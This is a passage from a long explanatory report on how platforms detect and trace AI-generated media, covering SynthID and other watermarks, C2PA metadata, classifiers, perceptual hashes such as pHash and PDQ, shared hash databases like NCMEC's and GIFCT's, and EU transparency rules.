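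Gowal and colleagues set the threshold by comparing an upload's score with the scores of images known to be marked or unmarked. Suppose they have 9,999 unmarked images, and four score at least as high as the upload. The estimated chance of an unmarked image scoring that high is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%. If the company accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 0.1%, the software reports a watermark. A similar test against marked images estimates how unusual the score would be if the upload had a watermark. When the two tests are inconclusive, the software can leave the image unclassified.

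### What SynthID survived

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of alteration, including compression, cropping, noise, photo filters and added text. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each alteration varied at random, and 99.72% at the harshest settings. Its weakest result was 98.06%, for several harsh alterations combined. The best competing system, from Meta, detected 90.62% at random strengths and 83.37% at the harshest.

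These are Google's own results, and they cover still images altered on a computer. The paper gives no comparable figures for video, which makes up much of the synthetic media that people repost.

Google's and OpenAI's checkers could still read their own companies' signals in files that Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded from real platforms. This is some evidence that the signals survive sharing, though each file had gone through one platform. Harsher treatment can defeat the detector. When EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, tested a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image, SynthID missed it.

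### OpenAI and others adopt SynthID

Nvidia was an early user of SynthID outside Google, adding it to videos from its Cosmos model in 2025. OpenAI began adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service on 19 May 2026, and extended it to audio on 31 July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company kept its C2PA metadata as well because metadata holds more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

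Other companies joined in the same months. The voice generator ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in June, according to *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists ElevenLabs as a partner alongside Apple, Nvidia, OpenAI and South Korea's Kakao. By May, Google had counted more than 100 billion marked images and videos.

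A platform can now identify some synthetic media after its metadata has been stripped, but it needs access to the detector and has to act on the result. In September, TikTok left OpenAI's test image unlabelled, four months after OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks. TikTok probably either wasn't checking for the watermark or wasn't using what it found.

### Who can run the detector

On 6 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector website to anyone who signs in. The site checks images, video and audio for watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models will follow "soon" (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). The site has daily limits and its terms ban automated bulk checking, so it suits a journalist with one suspicious clip but not a platform with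 millions of uploads.

Platforms can use OpenAI's checking service through a developer interface that opened in July, but the service covers only OpenAI's images and audio. Google could also give platforms direct access to its detector, since Gowal and colleagues describe offering it to other companies as a service.

Limits on access to watermark detectors have a security purpose, because anyone trying to remove a watermark can use a public detector to check whether the attempt worked. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* therefore recommends extra safeguards before a company opens its detector to the public. Tight limits protect the watermark but also make the detector harder for small platforms and independent researchers to use.

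Companies also use incompatible watermarks. Meta has its own, Content Seal, and TikTok's owner ByteDance has invisible watermarks for its tools. A detector generally reads only the marks it was built for, so a platform has to run several detectors to check an upload thoroughly.

A watermark check can't show that a file is free of AI. The generator may not use a watermark, the file may have been made before the generator added one, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. This problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. SynthID's encoder works separately from the image model, so a person running a model at home can leave that step out. *Media Integrity and Authentication* predicts that malicious content from open-source models will carry no marks.

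A positive result is much stronger evidence, but OpenAI warns on its help page that its checker confirms only that OpenAI's tools generated an image. The image may still be inaccurate, edited or in the wrong context.

### Thirteen companies and their detectors

In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS checked whether AI companies offered working detectors for their own material. New transparency rules in California and the EU had taken effect on 2 August. The test covered thirteen companies:

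- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
- Adobe, Grok, Midjourney and Mistral
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok

Seven of the thirteen companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Across 243 tests, only one of the remaining companies' detectors correctly identified every image from its own company's AI tool. This is a poor result because each detector was tested on the material it was built for. Some misses could be due to images that never received a mark and others to detectors that failed to read one, but the person checking the file gets the same unhelpful answer in both cases.

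An ordinary edit can cause Meta's detector to miss an AI image. In July, Reuters found that the tool failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping, according to EBU Spotlight. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

### Using a watermark to recover metadata

A watermark can carry a short message, called a payload, as well as a yes-or-no signal. If the payload is an identifier, it can lead back to metadata that a platform has removed. The process has five steps:

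1. The AI company writes a signed C2PA manifest for a new image and saves a copy in an online store under an identifier.
2. The encoder hides that identifier in the image.
3. A platform removes the manifest from the file, but the watermark survives.
4. Checking software on another platform reads the identifier and fetches the saved manifest.
5. The software compares the hash in the manifest with the hash of the file.

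SynthID-O has room for 136 bits. An identifier needs 37 bits to distinguish 137 billion files, so the watermark could hold three copies of it with 25 bits left over.

Repeating the identifier helps because the decoder misreads some bits. In Google's test, it read an average of 99.59% of the payload's bits correctly after random alterations. If errors were independent, it would read a single copy of a 37-bit identifier perfectly about 86% of the time, and three copies with a majority vote on each bit would raise that to 99.8%. Real errors probably cluster in the most damaged images, so three copies would help less.

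Whoever receives the image also needs access to the store. *Media Integrity and Authentication* says researchers still need to work out how to run such stores, including whether many companies should combine theirs. OpenAI's announcement describes SynthID only as a signal that remains when the metadata is gone, and doesn't mention looking up the image in a store.

### Microsoft's test of the combinations

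*Media Integrity and Authentication* compares three methods of establishing where a file came from.

| Method | What it provides | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | A detailed history and the signer's identity | Platforms and users can easily remove it |
| Invisible watermark | A short message inside the picture or sound | Detection can fail, and skilled attackers can remove or forge the mark |
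| Fingerprint | A match with a similar file in a database | False matches, and the cost of keeping the database |

The Microsoft researchers assumed that a company had applied all three to an image it made and signed on secure servers. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the company had signed, with its history unchanged.

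In those 20, either the file still has a valid manifest whose hash matches, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches. A fingerprint alone never gives high confidence, because two different images can have the same one.

The Decoder, a news site covering AI, emphasises in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* that only 20 of the 60 combinations succeed. The combinations are not equally common, so this doesn't mean a third of real files would pass. The Microsoft researchers expect most files to have no usable signal until more companies adopt C2PA.

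The main obstacle for reposted media is that its hash must match the stored manifest. Transcoding changes the file, so the hash no longer matches, and the checker has only low confidence in the result even if the watermark leads to the right manifest. Recovery works best when software has removed the manifest but left the rest of the file alone, which is not usually the case on social media.

However, "low confidence" here refers only to whether this is exactly the file that the company signed. A platform deciding whether to add an AI label needs to know only whether AI made or altered the picture, and a watermark can be good evidence of that even in a compressed copy.

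Microsoft recommends that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that they clearly separate any weaker results they do show. Showing only high-confidence results would prevent some misleading labels, but viewers would not be told about many transcoded deepfakes in which a detector had found a watermark. When the evidence is weaker, a label saying that a picture contains signs of AI generation or editing would be better than no label.

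### Real media that looks synthetic, and the reverse

Caution matters most when a correct signal gives a false impression. In one of Microsoft's examples, somebody uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a genuine photograph, and the tool properly marks the result. A platform that reads only the watermark may then label the whole photograph as AI-generated, which helps anyone who wants to discredit it. The full manifest could show which part changed and include a thumbnail of the original, so viewers could see how minor the edit was.

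The reverse attack gives an AI image a false record that identifies it as a camera photo. A checker can reject the record if it has an up-to-date list of trusted signers and information that someone has misused a certificate. If the list is out of date, even a careful checker may present the fake as authentic.

Skilled attackers can also remove invisible watermarks or add them to files where they don't belong. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive. Websites already claim to remove SynthID, though their claims don't prove that they can. A detector can guard against some forgeries by also checking whether the image matches a fingerprint the AI company stored when it generated the image.

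Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at UC Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that adopting Microsoft's approach across the industry would make it much harder to deceive the public, though skilled people and governments could still get around it. Microsoft itself has not committed to following the recommendations in all its products, according to The Decoder.

### Classifiers that need no mark

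A classifier looks for traces of the generation process, so it can cover material from companies that add no watermark. Google offers businesses an image classifier that, according to InfoQ (2026), analyses noise patterns and other irregularities in the pixels. Nvidia says its video classifier withstands compression, but EBU Spotlight got mixed results from a demonstration version.

*Media Integrity and Authentication* estimates that Microsoft's own classifiers could be about 95% accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. Readily available image classifiers did worse on difficult tests, where more than 30% of the images they flagged as AI-made were genuine. Deliberate attacks have reduced the share of deepfakes that some classifiers catch to below 30%.

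Even 95% accuracy is too low for automatic decisions about every upload. Suppose 10,000 of a million images are AI-made and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the AI images and 95% of the genuine ones. It flags 9,500 AI images and 49,500 genuine ones, so 84% of its flags are wrong. In the earlier watermark example, which had the same proportions, 9% of flags were wrong. A platform could still use the classifier to choose posts for human review.

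Small AI edits to real footage are harder to detect than fully generated images, which may have helped the Stolen Faces videos avoid AI labels.

Some video classifiers also depend on visible logos, which people often remove before reposting. *RobustSora* (Wang, Liu and Sun, 2025) tested ten models on 6,500 real and AI-generated videos, including AI videos with their logos removed and real videos with fake logos added. Accuracy changed by an average of 6.6 percentage points, and mostly fell. It fell most, by 11 to 14 points, on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2. A control test suggested that traces of the editing explained no more than two points.

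Classifiers also become less accurate when new generators appear. One classifier that Wang and colleagues cite was right about 97% of the time on videos like those in its training data, but only 79% of the time on others. A platform therefore has to keep retraining its classifier as people switch to newer tools.

### Images that went through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat

Few researchers test classifiers on files that real platforms have processed. Wang, Yang and colleagues did so in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), using images that had gone through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat. They tested whether software could identify the model that made an image, a different task from separating AI images from real ones.

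Their method uses a part of many image generators called an autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a compact code and turns the code back into pixels. Passing any picture through the autoencoder changes it slightly, and pictures from the same generator tend to change in a characteristic way. The researchers pass each picture through twice and measure how much each pass changes it. For each colour channel *k* (red, green or blue) and each of 16 levels of detail *b*, they compute

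$$z_{k,b}=\log E_{1}(k,b)-\log E_{2}(k,b)$$

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the sizes of the first and second changes. This gives 48 numbers per picture. The software compares them with the numbers for 100 reference pictures from the generator, both untouched and altered in six common ways, and returns a score. It can also use reference pictures from other sources to rule those out.

The researchers tested this on seven publicly available models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, and included ordinary photographs among the comparison images. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random picture from the right model scores higher than a random picture from elsewhere, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The table shows averages over the seven models.

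| Method and reference pictures | Untouched pictures | After Facebook, Telegram or WeChat |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 0.997 | 0.90 |
| New method, target model only | 0.982 | 0.86 |
| New method, plus unrelated sources | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| New method, plus the actual alternatives | 1.000 | 0.97 |

Platform processing weakened every version of the method. With reference pictures from all seven models, it still identified the right model for 87% of the platform-processed images, compared with 99.8% of untouched ones.

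The method gets its best results when it has the most information. A platform rarely knows every model that might have made an upload, so the 0.94 row is a more realistic guide than the last row. The method also needs the generator's autoencoder, which outsiders can get for open models but usually not for a company's private ones. It can't distinguish models that share an autoencoder. Within those limits, it covers a gap that watermarks leave, because open models are the easiest to run without adding a watermark.

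Repeated editing weakened detection far more than a single upload to a platform did. In a separate test with all the alternatives known, the AUROC fell from 0.98 after one alteration to 0.86 after two and 0.64 after three. A picture that several people have cropped, compressed and reposted could easily be altered three times. SynthID-O still detected 98% of its watermarks after harsh combined edits, but Google used different edits and pictures, so the results aren't directly comparable.

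## Can platforms recognise each other's known fakes by sharing fingerprints?

A platform that has identified a fake can help other platforms find copies, even if the file has no watermark and classifiers miss it. The platform computes a fingerprint of the file and adds it to a shared list, and the other platforms check uploads against that list. Companies already do this for child sexual abuse material, terrorist videos and intimate images, but the main shared lists don't cover political or financial deepfakes.

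### From picture to fingerprint

One altered pixel completely changes a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, so a list of these hashes would miss almost every copy that a platform has transcoded. Shared lists therefore rely mainly on perceptual hashes, which describe what the picture looks like. A common one, called pHash, turns an image into 64 bits. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large collection of images for training AI models, describes the steps:

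1. Software converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to 32 × 32 pixels, which leaves 1,024 brightness values.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites those values as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail.
3. It keeps the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. It finds the median of those 64 numbers, then writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

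If *p*(*x*, *y*) is the brightness of the pixel in column *x* and row *y*, the second step computes, apart from a constant factor,

$$F(u,v)=\sum_{x=0}^{31}\sum_{y=0}^{31}p(x,y)\,\cos\frac{\pi(2x+1)u}{64}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2y+1)v}{64}$$

The numbers *u* and *v* set how fine the pattern is across and down the picture. *F*(0, 0) is the total brightness, and *F*(1, 0) is large when the left side is brighter than the right. The third step keeps only the values with *u* and *v* between 0 and 7, so pHash discards fine detail, which is mostly what compression removes.

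Here is an invented example with eight numbers instead of 64. Suppose the original picture gives 41, −7, 12, −30, 5, 18, −2 and 9. The median is 7, so writing 1 for each number above it and 0 for each number below it gives the fingerprint 10100101. A recompressed copy gives 40, −6, 13, −29, 8, 17, −3 and 6. The median is still 7, but the fifth number is now above it and the eighth is below, so the fingerprint is 10101100. The fingerprints differ in two bits, so their Hamming distance is 2. Software reports a match if this distance is at or below a chosen limit.

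Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used perceptual hash for child abuse images. Outsiders can't easily test it because Microsoft controls access, so McKeown and Buchanan (2022) had to leave it out of their comparison in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*.

Facebook publicly released its alternative, PDQ, in 2019 so that others could use it and share hashes more easily, according to its *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). PDQ works much like pHash but keeps a 16 × 16 block of numbers, which gives a 256-bit hash. The documentation, as quoted in a software package on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in 31 bits or fewer.

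### How often unrelated images match

Suppose that every bit of a fingerprint is random, like a coin toss. The chance that two unrelated 64-bit fingerprints differ in at most 10 bits is

$$P=\frac{1}{2^{64}}\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{64}{i}\approx 10^{-8}$$

or about one in 100 million. But platforms make an enormous number of comparisons. If they check a billion uploads against a list of a million fingerprints, they make 10¹⁵ comparisons and get about ten million false matches, or one for every hundred uploads. The table shows what happens with other limits and a longer fingerprint.

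| Fingerprint | Differing bits allowed | Chance of a false match per comparison | False matches in 10¹⁵ comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 10 | 1 in 100 million | 10 million |
| 64 bits | 8 | 1 in 3.6 billion | 280,000 |
| 64 bits | 5 | 1 in 2.2 trillion | 450 |
| 256 bits | 31 | about 1 in 10³⁷ | practically none |

As with watermark detectors, fewer false matches mean more missed copies, but a longer fingerprint avoids much of this trade-off. Getting 216 heads in 256 coin tosses is far less likely than getting 54 in 64, even though the proportion is the same. PDQ can therefore match fingerprints that differ in up to 12% of their bits and still almost never match two random ones.

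Many real photographs, however, share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground or a face in the middle of a plain background. In the *MONET* collection, pHash gave some unrelated images fingerprints that differed by only one bit. If the bits were random, a pair that close would turn up about once in 280 quadrillion comparisons.

McKeown and Buchanan tested six kinds of perceptual hash on a million photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, comparing each photograph with 50 others chosen at random. PDQ fingerprints consistently differed in about half their bits, as expected for unrelated images. A method based on colours produced three groups of more than 20,000 photographs with identical fingerprints. The test shows which methods to avoid, but its 50 million comparisons are too few to measure a one-in-a-billion error rate.

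A larger problem is that different images can look nearly the same. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) tested 35 fingerprinting methods on lists of up to 98,985 images. Most of the false matches came from near-copies in a product catalogue. News photographs could cause false matches too, since several photographers often take nearly the same picture of a politician at a podium.

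### The existing lists

In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a list of fingerprints of child sexual abuse material. It also runs Take It Down, a service for people who think somebody may share sexual images of them from before they turned 18. The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII.org, which helps people stop the spread of non-consensual intimate imagery. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which has a database of terrorist and violent extremist content.

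The Tech Coalition, an association of 60 companies working against child sexual exploitation, runs a different kind of system called Lantern. It shares signals about accounts, web addresses and behaviour, as well as content.

The figures below come from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025), GIFCT (2025) and the Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*.

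| System | Who adds entries | Size | Who uses it | What a match leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC's list | NCMEC analysts, after at least three reviews | 12.1 million fingerprints at the end of 2025 | 78 companies | The company can remove the file and report it to NCMEC |
| Take It Down | People who submit images of themselves | Over 273,000 images and videos submitted in 2025 | Platforms that choose to take part | The platform can remove the file |
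| StopNCII | People who submit images of themselves | 2 million images in November 2025 | Partners including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Bluesky | The platform's moderators review the file under its own rules |
| GIFCT's database | Member companies | 2.3 million fingerprints at the end of 2024 | 24 services, some still connecting | Each company decides for itself |
| Lantern | Participating companies | Over 2 million signals since its launch | 31 companies | The company investigates accounts on its own service |

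Fingerprints work best for material that people keep circulating. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over 20 years. Software can recognise these repeats, so NCMEC's analysts see less of the same material and can spend more time on new abuse.

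Like NCMEC, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that also lists child abuse images, has people check every entry. Its assessors graded 514,831 images and videos by eye in 2025, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

The victim's own device computes the fingerprint for StopNCII, and the image never leaves that device. SWGfL says that if a partner finds a match that falls under its policies, it sends the file to its moderators, who may remove it and block further sharing. The service accepts AI deepfakes of real people as well as genuine images, according to Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing*. But the victim needs a copy on a device, so someone who has only heard about a deepfake can't submit it.

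According to SWGfL, Meta promised in November 2025, on StopNCII's fourth anniversary, that it would soon share fingerprints of intimate images it had removed from its own apps. This would help other platforms recognise the same images even if the victim never opened a case.

Sharing only fingerprints doesn't guarantee privacy. GIFCT describes its fingerprints as extremely difficult to turn back into the original, but Kazempourradi and colleagues cite research in which attackers reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ and PhotoDNA fingerprints. An organisation that holds fingerprints of intimate images therefore needs to keep them secure.

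GIFCT's members share fingerprints most urgently during attacks. When an attacker streams or publishes footage, GIFCT can activate its incident response framework, under which it warns members and they add fingerprints of the footage. It activated the framework 14 times in 2025, up from seven in 2024, according to its *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). Not every activation involves sharing fingerprints.

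Lantern can uncover activity that a list of known images would not reveal. In one case, Meta investigated a man who was sharing abuse material and appeared to be arranging payments, and it passed signals about him to other companies. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used them to find 18 accounts connected with suspected sales or purchases, and Microsoft found related Xbox accounts, according to the Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025*. BSR, which advises companies on human rights, wrote in its assessment of Lantern that it understood participants to be responsible for reviewing signals by hand and finding a breach of their own rules before acting.

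Companies shared nearly a million Lantern signals in 2025, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content. The 2024 figure for accounts was 102,082, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*. One large network can account for many of a year's closures, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean Lantern became less useful.

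### Companies outside the systems and incompatible fingerprints

More than 2,000 companies have registered to report child abuse material to NCMEC, and just over 300 reported some in 2025, but only 78 receive its fingerprints. The other 96% aren't necessarily failing to check uploads, since some may use another list or host few files, but a known file could still go unrecognised on many of their platforms.

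The gaps in the other systems are easier to connect to the routes that deepfakes take. The sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift, for example, spread from 4chan to Telegram and then to X. GIFCT's list of connected services included X but neither 4chan nor Telegram, and its database doesn't cover sexual images anyway. Engadget's list of StopNCII partners when Microsoft joined included none of the three. O'Brien noted in *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery* that Google was slower to join than much of the industry, and its partnership covers Search.

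Joining a fingerprint-sharing programme doesn't always mean that a company can use every entry, because companies use different matching tools. Of the 57 Tech Coalition members that answered its 2025 survey, 37 used PhotoDNA for images, 21 used Safer, a tool from the child-safety group Thorn, and 13 used PDQ. Many used more than one. For video, 15 used Safer, 12 used Google's CSAI Match and 10 used PhotoDNA for Video, while 13 had no video matching, compared with 17 in 2024.

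Fingerprints made by different methods can't be compared, and software can't convert one kind into another, so someone has to compute a new fingerprint from the original file. NCMEC and Thorn did this for more than 220,000 known abuse videos so that Google's and Meta's systems could match them, according to the Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*. The project has now processed more than 784,000 videos.

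NCMEC could make new kinds of fingerprints because it has the videos. StopNCII doesn't have its users' images, so if a partner needed a different kind of fingerprint, victims would have to submit their cases again. GIFCT has no originals either, and its members delete theirs after a time to comply with privacy laws. Not keeping the originals protects victims' privacy but makes the fingerprint lists harder to update when matching technology improves.

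### Material that no list covers

Platforms share fingerprint lists for child abuse, terrorism and intimate images. A fake announcement by a prime minister or a fake celebrity advertisement for a fraudulent investment doesn't belong on any of them unless it falls into one of those categories. Lantern admits financial companies and accepts signals about money, but only in connection with child sexual exploitation.

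This is partly because companies agree more about the worst material. GIFCT's members define terrorism differently, so its database is limited to severe content that most of them agree on. Even people applying the same rules disagree about political deepfakes, as the Oversight Board did over the fake video of the Scottish councillor.

A fingerprint also does not record how somebody used the picture. For example, the fake images of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump would have the same fingerprint on a satirical account as on Trump's own. This matters less for an intimate image, because the person in it objects to its publication whatever the caption. A list of political fakes would need to record why a company considered the file deceptive, and each platform would still have to examine any new post containing it.

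For networks like Stolen Faces, which told the same story in many different videos, information about the accounts would have been more useful than fingerprints. A system like Lantern could have let TikTok warn Instagram about those accounts, but Lantern itself doesn't accept signals about political deception.

### One attack, thousands of versions

Even when every company agrees that a video should come down, uploaders can change it until it no longer matches its shared fingerprint. After a man livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 15 March 2019, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) created a separate label for the fingerprints of material he had produced.

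At the end of 2024, about 13% of the 2.3 million fingerprints in GIFCT's database were labelled with a particular attack, and 30.68% of those were from Christchurch. That gives

$$2{,}300{,}000\times 0.13\times 0.3068\approx 92{,}000$$

fingerprints connected with one attack. The number of visibly different versions is smaller, because the database has an average of between five and six fingerprints for each distinct item. At that average, the Christchurch material would include about 16,000 items, though its own ratio could be quite different. Some of the items may also be still pictures or short extracts rather than copies of the whole video.

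One fingerprint isn't enough to catch every version of a known fake. Each version that differs too much to match needs its own entry in the shared database, and somebody has to find that version before adding its fingerprint.

Some simple edits defeat a perceptual hash more easily than heavy compression does. *MONET* lists flips, large crops, colour shifts and inserted watermarks among the changes that pHash misses. Flipping a picture left to right, which a viewer may hardly notice, reverses the sign of every *F*(*u*, *v*) with an odd *u*, which is half of the 64 numbers. Most of these then move to the other side of the median, so around 32 bits change, the same number that differ between two unrelated pictures.

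A platform can guard against mirroring by also computing the fingerprint of a mirrored copy of each upload. Cropping is harder to counter because an image can be cropped in many ways. Cropping also shifts the whole picture relative to the wave patterns, so many of the fingerprint's numbers change at once.

### New versions from a generator

Christchurch uploaders had to work from one recording, but someone with an image generator can make a new picture for every post, none of which would be a copy of anything on the list. This problem also affects child abuse material, where the lists are strongest. NCMEC has classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023, and the Tech Coalition notes that such material is harder to detect because nobody has seen it before.

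Companies increasingly use classifiers, which can recognise abuse in a new picture. The number of Tech Coalition members with image classifiers rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. The same approach would not work well for political deception, because detecting signs of AI in a video doesn't show whether its claim is false.

Another possibility is for AI companies to add the fingerprint of every image they generate before it leaves their servers. Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, designed such a registry. It would work as follows:

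1. The AI company computes a fingerprint of each new image, encrypts it, signs it and stores it in the registry.
2. Somebody who wants to check a picture submits its encrypted fingerprint.
3. The registry's computers count the differing bits without decrypting either fingerprint, and several organisations must cooperate to decrypt the result.
4. If nothing in the registry is close enough, a classifier examines the picture instead.

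The encryption matters because a leaked fingerprint could help somebody reconstruct part of a user's prompt. The fingerprint, called DinoHash, has 96 bits and comes from DINOv2, a neural network that learned to describe an image in nearly the same way after cropping, blurring or colour changes. Singhi and colleagues report that, after such changes, the average share of matching bits was 12% higher than with the best earlier watermarks and fingerprints.

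The registry would cover every version a participating company's tool makes, however many times a user runs the prompt. But a match would show only that AI made the image, whereas the existing lists identify files that somebody has judged harmful. Like watermarks, the registry would also miss most images from open models that people run at home.

The harder problem is the size of the shared list, because false matches increase with it. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' benchmark, the best copy detectors found 75.5% of altered images when the limit allowed one false match per ten million comparisons. The best method whose licence allows commercial use found 65.0%. At that error rate, a list of a million images would produce a false match for roughly one upload in ten. Google alone has counted more than 100 billion images and videos marked with SynthID, and a registry of 100 billion would produce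 about 10,000 false matches for every upload.

A stricter limit would produce fewer false matches but also find fewer altered copies. The detection rates are still relevant for a small list of known fakes. In the two-platform model described earlier, platform A had to catch more than 58% of re-uploads for a video to die out. The best methods exceed that rate on the benchmark, but the model's numbers were invented, and the benchmark's alterations may be easier or harder to detect than those people actually make.

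Watermarks and fingerprints can also support each other. When Kazempourradi and colleagues applied both to the same altered image copies, at least one worked on 69% of them. But adding a watermark can change an image's fingerprint. For 62% of images, it changed the fingerprint beyond the match limit of ISCC, an international standard for content fingerprints. An AI company that uses both should therefore compute the fingerprint after adding the watermark, so that the registered fingerprint matches the image people will share.

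### Encrypted messages

A shared fingerprint list is useful only where a platform can examine the file. In end-to-end encrypted messaging, only the sender and receiver can read a message, so the company's servers can't compute a fingerprint from the picture. The sender's phone could compute the fingerprint before encrypting the message and send it to the server, but *Outside Looking In* (2022) explains that this would reveal information about a private picture. The paper describes a proposal in which the server learns only whether the picture is on the list. Someone would still have to deal with false matches.

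*SoK* (2023), a survey of research on moderating encrypted services, applies the lowest error rate its researchers knew of for a perceptual hash, 3 in 100 million, to an estimated 4.5 billion harmless WhatsApp images a day. This gives 135 false matches daily. On Facebook, a moderator could look at those 135 pictures and dismiss them, but on an encrypted service, a person could check them only if the system exposed private messages.

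The survey found very few examples of perceptual hashing in encrypted messaging. GIFCT counts two encrypted messaging services among its members' products, but membership also gives companies access to research and warnings about attacks, so it doesn't show that these services match private pictures against the database. Someone can therefore forward a known deepfake to an encrypted group without it being checked, and a platform can first recognise the file when a member of the group posts it publicly.

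### Wrong and contested entries

A shared list also spreads mistakes. If one company wrongly adds a news photograph, every other member's software may flag it. NCMEC reduces this risk with its three reviews, but GIFCT relies on its members to decide what qualifies. Other members can record whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of entries had this feedback at the end of 2024. Most of the feedback agreed with the entry, but members probably don't choose entries to review at random, so it is weak evidence about the other 98%.

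Under GIFCT's rules, a match does not trigger automatic removal, so a company can catch errors if it reviews the post. A reviewer can see the matching upload but not the original file, which the company that added the fingerprint may have deleted. Someone who disputes a removal may therefore be unable to find out what the fingerprint was supposed to identify.

GIFCT's hash-sharing database was not open to independent review or audit when *Do You See What I See?* described it in 2022. In 2024, GIFCT brought in START, a research consortium on terrorism, to review the database with member companies and outside experts. GIFCT planned to implement the resulting recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025, according to VOX-Pol's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

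Attackers can also cause false matches deliberately. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite successful attacks on PDQ and PhotoDNA that altered an image until its fingerprint matched a chosen target. An attacker who knew a fingerprint on the list could make a harmless picture match it. A platform that removed matches automatically would then delete the posts of people who shared the picture, while one that sent matches to moderators would have more pictures to review.

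## What does the law require platforms to detect, keep or pass on?

Companies choose whether to join most of the shared fingerprint lists, and until recently they could also choose whether to label AI content or keep its metadata. Laws in the European Union, China, India and the United States now make some of this compulsory. Depending on the law, the duties apply when an AI tool generates a file, when somebody posts it, when a platform displays it, when a user takes a copy elsewhere, or when a victim asks for its removal.

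The rules are weakest when a copy leaves a platform. China requires platforms to write a record into the file. From 1 January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly removing such a record. The EU encourages platforms to preserve marks on synthetic media but has no clear rule against removing them.

### Generating the file

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name, to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and to make sure that people can detect the marks. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems that were already on the market. Luma was therefore not necessarily breaking the law when Rijsbosch and colleagues found no machine-readable signal in its files in September.

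The EU's executive body explains the duty in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. The guidelines aren't binding, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects national regulators to use them as their main reference. A provider's marks and detector must together meet four requirements:

- They are effective if people can use them to tell the provider's AI content from other content.
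- They are reliable if they give correct results under normal conditions.
- They are robust if they still work after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- They are interoperable if detection works across different companies' systems.

Providers have to meet these requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given cost and the state of the art. The Commission accepts easily lost metadata as the only mark in a few narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose output can't leave the car. This implies that a company whose videos end up on social media needs a stronger mark, such as an invisible watermark.

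The detection duty could help platforms, because many AI companies still seemed to have no public detector in August. The Commission wants providers to move to standard detectors that anyone can run, ideally on their own device. A platform could then check each upload once instead of running a separate detector for each AI company, but no standard exists yet for detecting watermarks.

The law still leaves a gap for open models. A company that offers a complete open-source image generator must mark its output, but a developer who releases only a model for others to build into their own software is encouraged, not required, to do so.

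The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that providers can follow to show that they comply. Signatories must use several layers of marking. The marks must withstand screenshots and attempts at removal, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but the Commission expects regulators to send them more requests for information.

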